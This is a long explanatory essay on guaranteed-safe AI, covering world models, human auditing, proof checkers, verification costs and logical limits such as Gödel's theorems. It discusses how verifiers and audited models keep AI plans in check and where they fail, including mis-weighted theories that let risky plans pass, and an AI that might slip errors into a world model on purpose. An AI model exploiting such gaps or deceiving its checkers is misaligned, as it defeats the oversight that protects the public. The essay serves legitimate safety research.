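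It would be hard to produce one from industry statistics, because individual jobs include both kinds of task. A hospital needs to schedule its operating theatres, which depends mainly on rooms, staff and equipment, but it also needs someone to persuade a frightened patient to accept treatment. The examples in the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues vary in the same way. For a system that allocates computing power in a data centre, the world model covers secure hardware, resource sharing and the barriers between users. For a medical diagnosis system, the world model would have to describe human physiology and disease, much of which is still unknown.

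### Whether the best plans need new science

Dalrymple expected the world model to need mostly known science and leave the ingenuity to engineering, but he allowed for some exceptions in the discussion under his 2022 post. An AI might notice that existing data already point to a better theory than the accepted one, and the modellers would have to repair such gaps before the AI could exploit them. He guessed that there were few. He thought existing data mostly can't settle the open questions in physics, because several theories fit the data equally well, so even a very powerful AI wouldn't get much further just by thinking harder about the same data.

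A critic in that discussion described the central problem of AI safety as building a system that gains understanding people don't yet have, in whatever fields an impressive achievement requires, without killing anyone. If that is right, Dalrymple's separation of known science from new engineering fails, because the planner would have to make discoveries to plan. The critic conceded that it was debatable how much new understanding people would need to end the period of greatest danger from AI, since humanity already gains such understanding collectively, though too slowly.

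Both could be right about different tasks. AlphaGo discovered its 37th move within the existing rules of Go, and planners may find equally surprising ways to arrange pumps, circuits or delivery routes using textbook physics. But a drug designer may have to find out what a protein does before anyone can say whether blocking it is safe. Dalrymple was thinking of one purpose, ending the period of danger, and known science might be enough for that. The capability cost includes the loss of every valuable plan that the check excludes, including those for new drugs.

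His argument about data is also stronger for fundamental physics than for biology. In biology, there may be a lot left to discover by combining existing measurements, and an AI with access to a laboratory can gather new data. Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI partly avoid this problem by saying their approach is for systems that can't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone.

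Some people doubt the hypothesis even for more ordinary engineering. A commenter on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a 2023 explanation of Dalrymple's proposal, disagreed with his claim that people could build a good enough model and fully understand it, particularly given limited computing power. The commenter thought it implausible that the approach could deliver a provably safe robot factory, and that something like that was about the least people would need from it. A robot factory requires no new physics, so this doubt is mainly about the amount of detail and computation.

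### What known physics can settle

Other critics say that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like the complete rules of chess, so a proof about a model can't guarantee much about the world. They also point to how little of the body anyone can simulate. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one cell. It was an unusually simple type of cell, with two billion atoms, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

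Supporters reply that the basic rules are complete for everyday purposes. The standard model of particle physics, together with general relativity, has matched every experiment at energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts. Breaking a chemical bond takes less than 10 electronvolts, which is less than a ten-billionth of that. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise think there is good reason to trust current theories completely in certain domains. They suggest that the specification also require the AI not to push the system outside those domains.

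Supporters also point out that a proof doesn't need a simulation. Take a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring of stiffness k. The total energy E never changes, and the energy stored in the spring, ½kx², can't exceed it. The weight can therefore never be further than

√(2E/k)

from its resting point. With an energy of 2 joules and a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, that is 20 centimetres. This limit holds for ever, and an engineer can derive it in one line without calculating where the weight is at any moment.

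The reply works well against the claim that science has no exact rules, but it helps less with the models that engineers need. Scientists usually model materials such as steel and seawater with a different approximation for each, and fill the gaps with measurements rather than deducing everything from particle physics. One critic argued that someone who knew only quantum field theory, and had never seen water freeze, would have no idea how it freezes under high pressure, where it forms unusual kinds of ice. Supporters answer that scientists understand many of the links between these levels well and know what each approximation leaves out. That seems true of some materials and much less true of living cells. A limit like the one for the spring also requires a simple conserved quantity, and nobody knows of such a quantity for keeping a patient alive.

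Dalrymple and colleagues explain that even perfect knowledge of physics wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that don't follow from the laws of physics. For example, theobromine, a compound in chocolate, can kill a dog at a dose per kilogram that people tolerate well, because dogs break it down much more slowly. To predict this, a modeller has to know which enzymes each animal has and how well they work. Evolution could have produced different enzymes without breaking any law of physics, so the modeller can learn these facts only through observation. Dalrymple and colleagues say that people must infer such facts from data and allow cautiously for what the data leave uncertain.

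A cautious model can sometimes avoid most of the biology, as the test for viruses that can enter human cells tries to do. Supporters propose an even simpler check for machines that make DNA. Each machine would make only sequences that a biosafety board had approved and digitally signed, and it would verify the signature first. The verifier would then need no model of the body. But the board would have to understand what each new sequence does before a machine could make it. The check would be reliable, but for new medicines it would amount to human review of each plan, with the same capability cost.

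### When the science is missing

If a plan is safe only because of a fact that nobody has established, the verifier has to reject it until people have extended the model. The history of bridges suggests how long this could delay useful projects. To show the value of theory, Dalrymple and colleagues say that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. But a verifier that required a good theory in 1870 would also have rejected many of the bridges that stayed up, and towns might have waited decades for a crossing.

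Part of the capability cost is then a delay. In the earlier water network example, the best safe policy saved the city 40 million a year more than the best one that engineers could understand. If the safety of the first policy depends on how a new pipe coating ages, and finding that out takes five years, the city loses 200 million by using the second policy in the meantime. After that it loses nothing more, provided that people can understand the extended model. If a plan is valuable only now, such as a treatment during an epidemic, delaying it for five years has the same effect as rejecting it.

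People can sometimes extend the model without explaining the new effect. Doctors used general anaesthetics for generations without knowing how they worked, because they could observe how often patients came to harm. If none of the 3,000 patients in a drug trial suffers serious harm, the rate of such harm is probably below 0.1%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. The modellers can enter that limit as they would a measured error rate. But it applies only to that drug and to patients like those in the trial, and a one-year trial won't detect harm that takes ten years to appear. A theory of how the body handles a class of drugs could be used to check thousands of plans rather than just one.

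An AI could speed up the search for theories as well as for plans. It might propose a mechanism, suggest an experiment to test it, and explain the result to the people who maintain the world model. This would help most where a plan is hard to follow because it combines many new mechanisms that people could learn one at a time, and least where the AI's knowledge is a pattern in a huge amount of data with no simpler mechanism behind it.

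The experiments are themselves plans, and the verifier has to judge them with a model that doesn't yet contain the effect they are meant to reveal. Scientists deal with this by starting small, in a sealed laboratory or with a tiny dose, so that the verifier only has to use the model to check that any harm will stay contained. But some facts can't be learned on a small scale. A government can't find out how a whole population will respond to a new currency by trying it on a hundred volunteers, and a full-scale trial would have most of the risks of the plan itself.

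## Whether people can understand a world model detailed enough to be useful

Even when scientists have filled every gap in a model, it may be too large for people to read. A safety model of a city's water network might have to cover every pipe, valve and pump, the chemistry of the treatment works, and the habits of half a million customers. If nobody can vouch for all of that, the city must either take the model on trust or use a simpler one that rejects some good plans.

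### What counts as understanding

One person can understand a very small model completely. An engineer can keep the reservoir's three rain probabilities and three gate settings in her head and predict what the model will do, but nobody understands a national electricity grid this way.

Dalrymple's Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis therefore requires only that a group of people understand the model, as people understand existing science. No biologist knows all of biology, but each established result has somebody who can explain and defend it. In a model of the water network, a hydraulic engineer could vouch for the part covering the pipes, a chemist for the treatment works and a statistician for the customers.

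The weak points of a world model are the connections between its parts. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software reported thrust in American units and another team's software treated the figures as metric. A model with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs that might be mismatched in this way. Engineers reduce the problem by writing a contract for each part. The contract for the rainfall part might specify that its output never exceeds two units an hour, and the author of the reservoir part could then rely on that limit without having to understand meteorology. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend the same method for verifying AI systems with many components. But a contract covers only the effects it mentions, so a limit on the volume of rain doesn't cover the mud that the rain washes into the gate.

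People could also use AI tools to inspect the model and report on it. This is a weaker kind of understanding, because the tools may themselves be opaque. People would have to trust a tool's report that the model is sound, but if the tool found a specific mistake, such as water flowing uphill, they could confirm it themselves.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would give if it worked:

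| Level | World model | What people rely on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data and the system's design | Nothing they can inspect |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Tests of its predictions |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models with probabilities | Tests, such as whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have proposed |
| 3 | One or more causal models, possibly written with a machine's help | A full audit by human experts |
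| 4 | A model proved to be a sound abstraction of the laws of physics | The laws and the proof |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | The specification and the proof |

Only Level 3 explicitly requires people to audit the whole model. A Level 4 model could in principle be enormous and unreadable, as long as people understood the laws of physics and the program that checks the proof. That would remove most of the need for readability, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect this approach to require an immense amount of computation.

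Level 5 suits claims about what the AI itself does. For example, a proof could show that a program never sends the gate more than one command an hour, even in a drought or a flood. But no proof at this level can show that the reservoir won't overflow, because in some possible world enough rain falls to overflow it.

For most plans with physical effects, people therefore choose in practice between testing a world model and auditing it. Where engineers can't write an adequate model by hand, Dalrymple and colleagues expect machines to learn one or write one as a program. They place machine-written programs at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them.

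### When readable hypotheses predict worse

The same difficulty came up earlier in "learning the prior", a proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He worried that ordinary training gives a neural network the wrong *prior*, which *notes on learning the prior* describes as roughly what the network expects to see beforehand. Barnes (2021) explains a simplified version of Christiano's solution in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*.

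Her example is a set of labelled dog photos in which every husky stands on snow. A network may learn that white pixels in the lower half of a photo mean "husky", and then fail on a husky standing on grass. People who have never heard of huskies would still find it more plausible that the word refers to a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. The method therefore searches for written instructions Z that maximise

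log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z).

Prior(Z) is how plausible a person finds the instructions before seeing the labelled photos. P(y | x, Z) is the probability that a person who accepts the instructions gives photo x its correct label y, and the sum runs over all the labelled photos. The rule about snow and the rule about fluffy dogs fit those photos equally well, so the choice between them depends on the human prior. People then apply the chosen instructions to new photos.

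The instructions correspond to the readable world model in guaranteed-safe AI, and both have to produce the predictions themselves. If a network predicted by hidden reasoning and then added a plausible explanation, the explanation might have nothing to do with how the network made the prediction. For the same reason, a verifier has to calculate with the model that people audited, not with a better one that the audited model is supposed to summarise.

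Barnes says the core difficulty is finding a way to represent Z that captures everything a neural network could learn, is easy to search for, and remains understandable. A text containing everything a vision network knows about images would be extremely long. Diagrams can help people recognise dogs, because people are good at visual tasks like this, but it is much less clear what would help them follow instructions about how proteins fold.

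If the best readable instructions label 85% of new photos correctly and a network labels 95% correctly, insisting on readable instructions loses ten percentage points of accuracy. In guaranteed-safe AI, a similar loss would appear as a vaguer model and more safe policies rejected by mistake. In the water network example, the best safe policy saves 100 million a year. The verifier might accept a policy that saves 95 million if it uses a very accurate but opaque simulator, and one that saves 75 million if it uses the most detailed model that people understand. Insisting on a readable model would then cost the city 20 million a year. But the city can't simply switch to the simulator, because nobody can vouch for it and the risk might be higher.

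Barnes also considers a compromise in which Z is a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". She compares this to helping a blind person label photos. Written instructions would have to explain how to find an edge from individual pixels, whereas with an annotated network the person only has to know that the detectors for ears, tail and fluffy coat have fired. Engineers modelling a dam could similarly leave a crack detector opaque and keep the rest of the model readable.

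But the notes may be wrong. A snow detector labelled "husky detector" would do just as well on the original photos, so the method relies on people noticing that the detector responds to snow and ignores the dog's ears and tail.

Nobody knows whether everything a network has learned can be put into a form people can read. A little encouraging evidence comes from OpenAI Microscope, a collection of images showing what the parts of several vision networks respond to. According to Barnes, the team that built it learned a lot from it about telling dog breeds apart.

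If the written knowledge is too long for anyone to read, the proposal is for AI systems to help people find and judge the relevant passages, for example by debating each other. A critic objected that people are bad at judging how plausible even simple claims are, and that nobody knows how to combine such judgements when thousands of claims may interact. One reply was that people might only have to judge whether each change makes the whole more or less plausible. That is easier, but a change that looks harmless may still conflict with a part the judge has never read.

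### World models written as programs

DeepMind's MuZero plans well with a model that nobody can read. It learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games without being given the rules. It plans with a neural network trained to predict only what helps it choose moves, such as future rewards and who is likely to win. The network's internal states are lists of numbers that don't have to correspond to stones on a board. In Go, chess and shogi, MuZero played about as well as its predecessor AlphaZero, which used the actual rules. The rules of Go are therefore a short, readable model that also supports superhuman play.

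Language models can produce readable models of other environments by writing them as programs. WorldCoder, an early system from 2024, uses a language model to write Python code for the possible states and actions, the effect of each action, and the reward, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). For the reservoir, the effect of an action would take about one line of code, which subtracts the water released and adds the rain. A planner then runs the code without having to call the language model again. In *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024), Dainese, Merler and colleagues used a tree search over possible programs and let the language model correct its code after feedback. They hoped that such models would be fast, interpretable and able to learn from little data.

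*PoE-World* (2025) builds a world model out of many small programs and combines their predictions. In a standard combination of this kind, the probability of a next state s′ is proportional to

p₁(s′)^w₁ × p₂(s′)^w₂ × … ,

where each p is one program's prediction and each w is the weight it gets. An auditor can read one small program easily, but the final prediction also depends on all the other programs and their weights.

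The researchers tested PoE-World on the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and on altered versions that rearranged the same kinds of objects. Montezuma's Revenge is hard because a player has to do a lot before earning any points. PoE-World learned from a short demonstration that scored no points. With a planner added, it earned a positive score in both versions of the game, which none of the other methods tested, including WorldCoder, did.

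They also trained a policy inside the readable model before training it further in the real game, and it learned faster than a policy trained only in the real game. This setup pairs a readable model with an opaque policy, as in proposals for guaranteed-safe AI, but it has no verifier to check the policy.

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn written rules and records of play into a Python program. A conventional planner then used the program to try out many possible continuations of a game. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports that, on a set of new board games, this combination beat a language model that chose its moves directly. A planner using a readable model can therefore outperform one kind of opaque system. But the result doesn't show how much capability a planner loses by using a readable model,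 because the opponent wasn't a planner with a learned, opaque world model like MuZero's.

*Mind-Studio* (2026) aims to describe each Atari game's objects in a single program instead of many weighted rules. It turns the program's predictions into images and compares them pixel by pixel with the real game. Other researchers have applied programs of this kind to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games whose rules the player has to discover. *OPINE-World* (2026) directs exploration first at errors in the model's ontology, its list of the kinds of things that exist in the game. A similar method would be useful for safety models, where the worst omission may be a whole mechanism that nobody listed.

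*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) explains that people can inspect, replay and verify such a program separately from the language model that wrote it. The program may still be long or hard to follow.

### Accurate on average, wrong where it matters

A world model can pass an accuracy test and still be a bad basis for planning. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* repeats the experiment by Lehrach and colleagues on tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. It then examines their test for accepting a program as a world model, which measured how accurately the program predicted the results of moves in randomly played games. The paper looks at rules that seldom apply and concludes that passing the test doesn't establish that the program is good enough to play with.

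Suppose a program that models a game omits a rule that applies to one random move in 10,000. The program is then 99.99% accurate on random moves, and there is a 90% chance that a test of 1,000 random moves won't include a move where the missing rule applies. But if the rule lets a player win, a strong opponent may use it in every game.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a warehouse delivery robot has trained mostly in the main corridor and finds a shortcut it has rarely used. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts drive through it. Delgrange proposes that a world model should estimate how reliable it is in different situations, so that the verifier can treat the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has collected more data.

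Delgrange also proposes having language models write world models in PRISM, a language that existing verification programs can read. The reservoir model would be easy to write in it. When the verifier finds a way to violate the specification, the language model would revise the PRISM program and try again. Delgrange reports no experiments. This loop could find contradictions between the program and its specification, but finding the forklifts would require observing the warehouse.

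Human readers can catch some mistakes that random tests miss. Anyone who knows the game can see that a rule is missing from the program, even if the rule rarely applies. This is probably the main advantage of auditing a model over testing it. But auditors can only notice that a fact is missing if they know it, so an auditor who has never heard about the forklifts won't notice that the model leaves them out.

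The results from games are probably weak evidence about whether people could audit a model of a city. Every video game runs on a program, so an exact program exists, but nobody has one for a city. A game can also be restarted after every mistake. The PoE-World researchers manually corrected the software that recognised objects, so their system could start from a list of objects. For a dam, engineers would first have to decide which features of the concrete to track. Language models may also remember the rules of familiar games from their training. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* therefore included a game whose moves its language model could not recall. All these experiments were about predicting and playing well, so they don't show how well a person could audit the programs.

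Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI have a more practical example in Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned entirely in a simulation fitted to data. The contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber was the hardest part to model. The researchers approximated it with three extra springs in the simulation, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat many human players. Nobody has proved how large the approximation's error can be, so a safety guarantee couldn't rest on it. But the robot's success is evidence that a short description of a complicated material is sometimes enough.

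### Whether the problem has only been moved

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that guaranteed-safe AI has only moved the safety problem "around a bit". Its developers still have to convince him that their world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, listing the dangers and asking directly why each one would or wouldn't be a problem.

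He is right that no proof about a model can show that the model is true. But people may find it easier to judge the model than to judge the plan directly. To approve the network's plan for the reservoir, the engineers would have to understand why it opens the gate at level 1, whereas to approve the model they have to know how much rain can fall in an hour, which they can look up in weather records. In a field without such records, judging the model instead of the plan may not help at all.

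Threat modelling also needs a complete list of dangers, and a reviewer still has to work out whether an opaque plan would cause any of them. A world model puts the list in a form that a verifier can check plans against automatically, which is a considerable advantage when the plans are opaque.

In the discussion under Dalrymple's 2022 post, a commenter said that people are bad at judging formal statements, even ones only a few hundred lines long, and asked why designers shouldn't rely on people's informal judgement instead. Dalrymple replied that informal judgement is inconsistent between people and within one person, and that it is even less reliable for plans than for outcomes. He added that laws, which are also formal limits on behaviour, have greatly reduced harm. That is a good reason to write the rules down, but it doesn't show that people can check a very long set of them.

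The amount of reading may be manageable. Suppose a world model has 100,000 lines and one serious error in every 100 lines, or 1,000 errors in total. An expert who checks 100 lines an hour needs 1,000 hours, about half a working year. If each expert finds 80% of the errors independently of the others, about eight remain after three experts and probably none after five. But the experts won't be fully independent. If the whole profession wrongly believes that a valve can't fail in a certain way, a sixth expert will miss that error too.

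Supporters expect AI to help with this. An assistant could draft parts of a model, suggest changes and look for consequences that would surprise the people in charge. It might show the engineers, for example, that in their model the reservoir can fill overnight with the gate wide open. They would probably see at once that something was wrong, even if they had read past the faulty line several times.

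The supporters don't want to automate the modelling completely, because an AI could introduce errors by accident or on purpose. They want narrow assistants skilled in the modelling language, and final models that people can audit in full. They cite WorldCoder as evidence that such assistants are becoming possible. WorldCoder is evidence that machines can draft models, but faster drafting also gives the auditors more to read. If the auditors can't keep up, they will be tempted to let other AI tools do the audit, which will then be no more trustworthy than those tools.

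Another commenter asked whether people should find a way to trust AI systems without vetting every change to a world model. Dalrymple said he would prefer this but doubted that such methods would be ready before someone built very powerful AI. He saw audited models as protection in the meantime.

### One audit, many plans

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that developers have an incentive to skip expensive safety measures. Developers have to repeat a thorough set of tests for every new AI system, but they can reuse specifications and verification methods, so the cost per system falls as the number of systems grows. They can also reuse a world model, so its cost per plan falls as they use it to check more plans.

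Suppose auditing the model of a water network takes 4,000 working days, and keeping it up to date takes another 400 days a year. Reviewing one pumping policy by hand takes ten days, and checking it against the model takes almost no human time. A city that adopts a new policy every week would spend 520 days a year on manual reviews, so the model would save 120 days a year after upkeep and take 33 years to make up the time spent on the audit. If ten similar cities shared the model and its upkeep, they would save a combined 4,800 days a year and make up the audit time in ten months.

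This compares only the amount of work. Human reviewers would still reject an opaque plan after ten days, so even a single city might find the audit worthwhile if it let the city use a much better policy.

Sharing a model also means that one error in it can let through bad plans in all ten cities, whereas a reviewer who misjudges a plan approves only one bad plan. If the cities use strong planners, several of the planners may produce plans that rely on the same error. The cities could put some of what they save into a more careful audit, or have a second team build a separate model and accept only plans that pass under both. The second option would catch more errors but would also reject more good plans.

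The saving depends on how many tasks one model covers. Thousands of towns could share a model of pipes and pumps, but the owners of an unusual chemical plant have to pay for the whole audit themselves because their model covers only that plant.

### Safeguarded AI and Scientist AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, supports this kind of research through its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple wrote the programme's founding plan, which by March 2024 had superseded much of his 2022 post. One part of the programme pays researchers to develop a language for world models that can express both probabilities and nondeterminism. Supporters say experts will also need software to edit a model together and track its versions.

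In early 2025, one supporter conceded that guaranteed-safe AI had produced no compelling demonstrations, but said that projects funded by ARIA and others should serve as tests. Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI* estimates that the field has the equivalent of 10 to 100 full-time workers, and names ARIA and LawZero, the non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, among those involved. The outputs it lists are two benchmarks, an essay and a workshop report, but no audited world model of a large physical system.

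Bengio's Scientist AI relies less on people to write the model. In the early version that Dalrymple and colleagues outline, a neural network learns to estimate P(T | D), the probability of a theory T given the data D, and to propose theories in proportion to their probability. The theories can be causal models that people can inspect. To encourage this, the designers can require that translating a theory into ordinary language and back introduce as little error as possible. The network that proposes the theories and estimates their probabilities remains opaque.

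The verifier can then average the theories' risk estimates, as in the gambling game with ten levers:

P(harm | D) = Σ_T P(harm | T) · P(T | D).

Suppose the network finds three theories about rain at the small reservoir. Under the first, each hour's rain is independent of the last, and Plan B has a 1% risk. Under the second, heavy rain makes more heavy rain likely, and the risk is 3%. Under the third, a stormy season has begun, and the risk is 20%. If the theories' probabilities are 70%, 25% and 5%, the average risk is 2.45% and the plan fails the 2% limit. If the network mistakenly gives the third theory a probability of only 1% and adds the other 4 percentage points to the first, the average falls to 1.69% and the plan passes.

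The engineers could understand all three theories without noticing this mistake, because the mistake is in the weights the network gives them. Using the worst plausible theory instead wouldn't help if the network wrongly judged the right theory implausible or never proposed it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that with more training the network's estimates should approach the correct probabilities, and that sampling can help measure the remaining error. They place the method at Level 2, or at Level 4 if the model passes additional checks. At Level 2, people can test whether the network gives enough weight to theories that scientists already hold, but they can't test this for a theory that no scientist has thought of.

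## What it costs to prove a plan safe, and which safe plans cannot be proved

People can fully understand a world model and still lack the computing time to check a plan against it. Suppose a water network has 60 valves, any of which may stick open or shut. The model needs only a line or two for each valve, but the valves can stick in 2^60 combinations, or about a billion billion. A computer that tests a billion combinations a second would need more than 36 years to test them all. Chess has the same problem, since its rules fit on a page but its endgame tables take up terabytes.

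A proof can replace this search. If an empty tank can hold all the water the pumps could deliver in a day, it can't overflow that day, whichever valves stick. This one-sentence argument covers every combination. So how much work a check takes depends on whether such an argument exists, how long it is, and who has to find it.

### Who finds the proof and who checks it

A formal proof is a list of statements. Each one either is an axiom, such as a line of the world model, or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A program can check the list, and nobody has to understand why the proof works. Finding the proof may take great ingenuity, so guaranteed-safe designs leave that to the AI. The AI doesn't have to be honest, because the checker rejects any faulty step, whether or not the fault is deliberate.

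Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from Level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to Level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. They argue that Level 9 is enough for formal proofs, since people need to understand only the checker's few hundred lines of code. If people also had to read the proofs, the verifier would have to reject every plan with an unreadable proof, which would bring back the capability cost.

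*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp, 2016) gives an even smaller checker, written in 25 lines of Python. It checks proofs that a set of yes-or-no conditions can't all hold at once. Each step of a proof must list the earlier statements it uses, in the right order. The untrusted program can do this extra work so that the trusted checker stays simple. A faster version of the checker got through 280 proofs in 14 minutes, while a standard checker, which had to work out these details, took more than a day.

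Proof assistants, the programs in which people write formal proofs, are much larger, at tens of thousands of lines of code according to *Truth Without Comprehension* (2025). But much of that code only helps people write proofs, and mistakes in it do no harm if a small core rechecks the result. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues point out that Coq, the proof assistant they used, has such a core.

Even a correct checker can't verify that the formal problem is the one people meant to solve. *The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024) lists three things people must accept before they rely on a machine-made proof: that they have expressed the problem correctly in formal terms, that the program that writes it out is correct, and that the checker is correct. Nobody can formally guarantee the first of these. For a plan, people therefore have to judge the world model and the specification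 themselves.

### A proof of 200 terabytes

A short question can require a very long proof. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem asks whether the whole numbers from 1 to n can each be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek showed that this is possible for n = 7,824 but not for n = 7,825 in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016). A computer can check a successful colouring in a second. To show that none exists for n = 7,825, they had to rule out all 2^7825 colourings, a number with 2,356 digits.

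Most safety claims are like the claim about 7,825. One bad sequence of events shows that a plan is dangerous, but a proof of safety has to show that no sequence the model allows is bad. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues note that, in the worst case, claims of this kind are unlikely to have short certificates.

Heule and colleagues split the problem into a million cases and solved them in about 35,000 processor hours, or two days on 800 cores. The proof was almost 200 terabytes, which ordinary compression reduced to 14 terabytes, and checking it took another 16,000 processor hours. They also published a 68-gigabyte file that records how they divided up the cases. Anyone can rebuild the proof from this file, but that takes about 13,000 processor hours before the checking starts. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues later repeated the check with a program they had proved correct. In their format the proof grew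 to 389 terabytes, and the check took 2,608 days of processor time.

Heule and colleagues call such proofs, from a human point of view, "a giant heap of random information". But the program that formalized the problem has only 19 lines, so people can confirm that the computer answered the right question and then rely on the answer. Guaranteed-safe AI needs the same arrangement. The owner of a dam might pay for two days on a large computer to check a ten-year operating plan, but a controller that has to make a new decision every second couldn't wait that long.

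Nobody knows whether the theorem about 7,825 has a short proof. *Truth Without Comprehension* explains that some true statements have no short proof within a given set of axioms and rules. It also mentions a 2-petabyte proof, ten times as large as the one for 7,825, for a similar problem with five colours and sums of the form a + b = c.

A planner can reduce the time a proof takes. Heule and colleagues first expected to need 300,000 hours, but saved most of that by tuning how their program split up the cases. A planner can also choose a plan that is easier to prove safe. Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on guaranteed-safe AI, gives the example of a program whose search time is unpredictable. If engineers make it stop searching after a fixed period and switch to a simple backup, they can prove when the whole program will finish. The town then loses only any better plan that a longer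 search would have found.

### When a model yields no proof

The colouring problem is finite, but water levels and speeds vary continuously, so a model that contains them has infinitely many states. Sometimes a formula covers them all, as it did for the climbing aircraft in ACAS X. The logician Alfred Tarski found a procedure that can determine whether any statement built from sums, products and comparisons of real numbers is true, although it can take too long to be practical. If the model also contains switches and counters, it may be as hard to predict as an arbitrary computer program, and no procedure can answer every question about how such programs behave.

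Without a formula, the verifier can divide each quantity's range into intervals and check every combination. Ten quantities with 100 intervals each give 10^20 combinations. Wider intervals reduce that number but make the model less precise, so the verifier rejects more safe plans.

If a proof can't be obtained, Dalrymple and colleagues would accept something weaker. A Level 6 verifier tests the system at random and would cover every possible input if it ran forever. A Level 8 verifier can also report how much it hasn't covered yet. They consider Level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee, but the verifier gives an upper bound on the true risk only from Level 9.

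Random testing can answer some questions with little compute. If three million simulated runs of a reservoir produce no overflow, we can be 95% confident that the risk per run in the model is below one in a million. This works only if the model contains probabilities. A nondeterministic model of drivers has no distribution to sample from, and millions of random runs might never include the one response that causes a crash.

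### What Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees

Omohundro argued from Gödel's completeness theorem that any safety property a system actually has must have a formal proof. He was replying to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a post that urged extreme scepticism about strong guarantees in the near term.

The theorem covers only first-order logic, in which statements can generalise about objects but not about sets of objects. If a statement is true in *every* structure (any collection of objects, real or imaginary) that satisfies the axioms, then it has a finite proof from those axioms.

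Suppose the reservoir's axioms don't rule out a jammed gate, but this gate will never jam. The reservoir is safe, but nobody can prove it, because the axioms are also true of a reservoir that overflows when its gate jams. Omohundro would add the belief that the gate never jams as an axiom. Cryptographers do the same when they assume that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Omohundro acknowledges that a false assumption can undo every guarantee that rests on it. So people can prove the reservoir safe only after they have done the work of building a world model, which is finding the right belief and deciding to rely on it.

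A plan that runs forever can also be safe without being provably safe. Suppose a controller goes through all possible proofs from the axioms, one an hour, and floods the valley if it ever reaches a proof that 0 = 1. If the axioms are consistent, it will never find one, so it is safe. But proving its safety from those axioms would also prove that they are consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that consistent axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove their own consistency.

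This doesn't contradict the completeness theorem. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) explains in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that first-order axioms can't describe the whole numbers alone. They are also true of structures with extra "numbers" beyond all the ordinary ones. In some of those structures the controller does flood the valley, but at an hour that is one of the extra numbers and so never comes in reality. Second-order logic, which can generalise about sets, excludes the extra numbers, but no proof system for it is both reliable and complete.

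Nobody would want that controller, and a time limit avoids this gap. If the model is finite and the plan runs for a day, a computer can in principle check every case, and the record of its work is a proof. But the completeness theorem puts no limit on a proof's length. Omohundro is right that a proof is equally valid whatever its size, but a longer proof generally takes the town more computing time to check.

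Omohundro has a better argument that doesn't depend on the theorem. Complex systems are very unlikely to be safe by accident, so a competent designer already has an argument for why the system is safe. Formal proofs seem to be only four to ten times as long as informal ones, so writing that argument out in full should be feasible. This is convincing for a chip that people designed, but a neural network that learned by trial and error may have no such argument. Omohundro thinks nobody should expose the public to a system if they can't prove a limit on its risk. That may well be the right rule, but it accepts the loss of capability and doesn't reduce it.

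### A theorem about safe and trusted systems

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. They define them strictly:

- *Safe*: the system never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know".
- *Trusted*: people assume that the system is safe.
- *Artificial general intelligence*: whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a task, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

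Their 2026 conference version, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, replaces "safe" with "accurate" and "artificial general intelligence" with "human-level reasoning".

In the simplest version of the proof, the system is a verifier, A, that judges whether programs eventually stop. The proof uses a program, G, that runs A on G's own code. G runs forever if A outputs that G stops, and stops at once if A outputs anything else.

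If A reported that G stops, the report would be wrong, so a safe A never reports it, and G therefore stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and be certain that G stops, but A can't report it without becoming unsafe. An improved verifier might accept G, but someone could then write a new program that calls the improved verifier in the same way.

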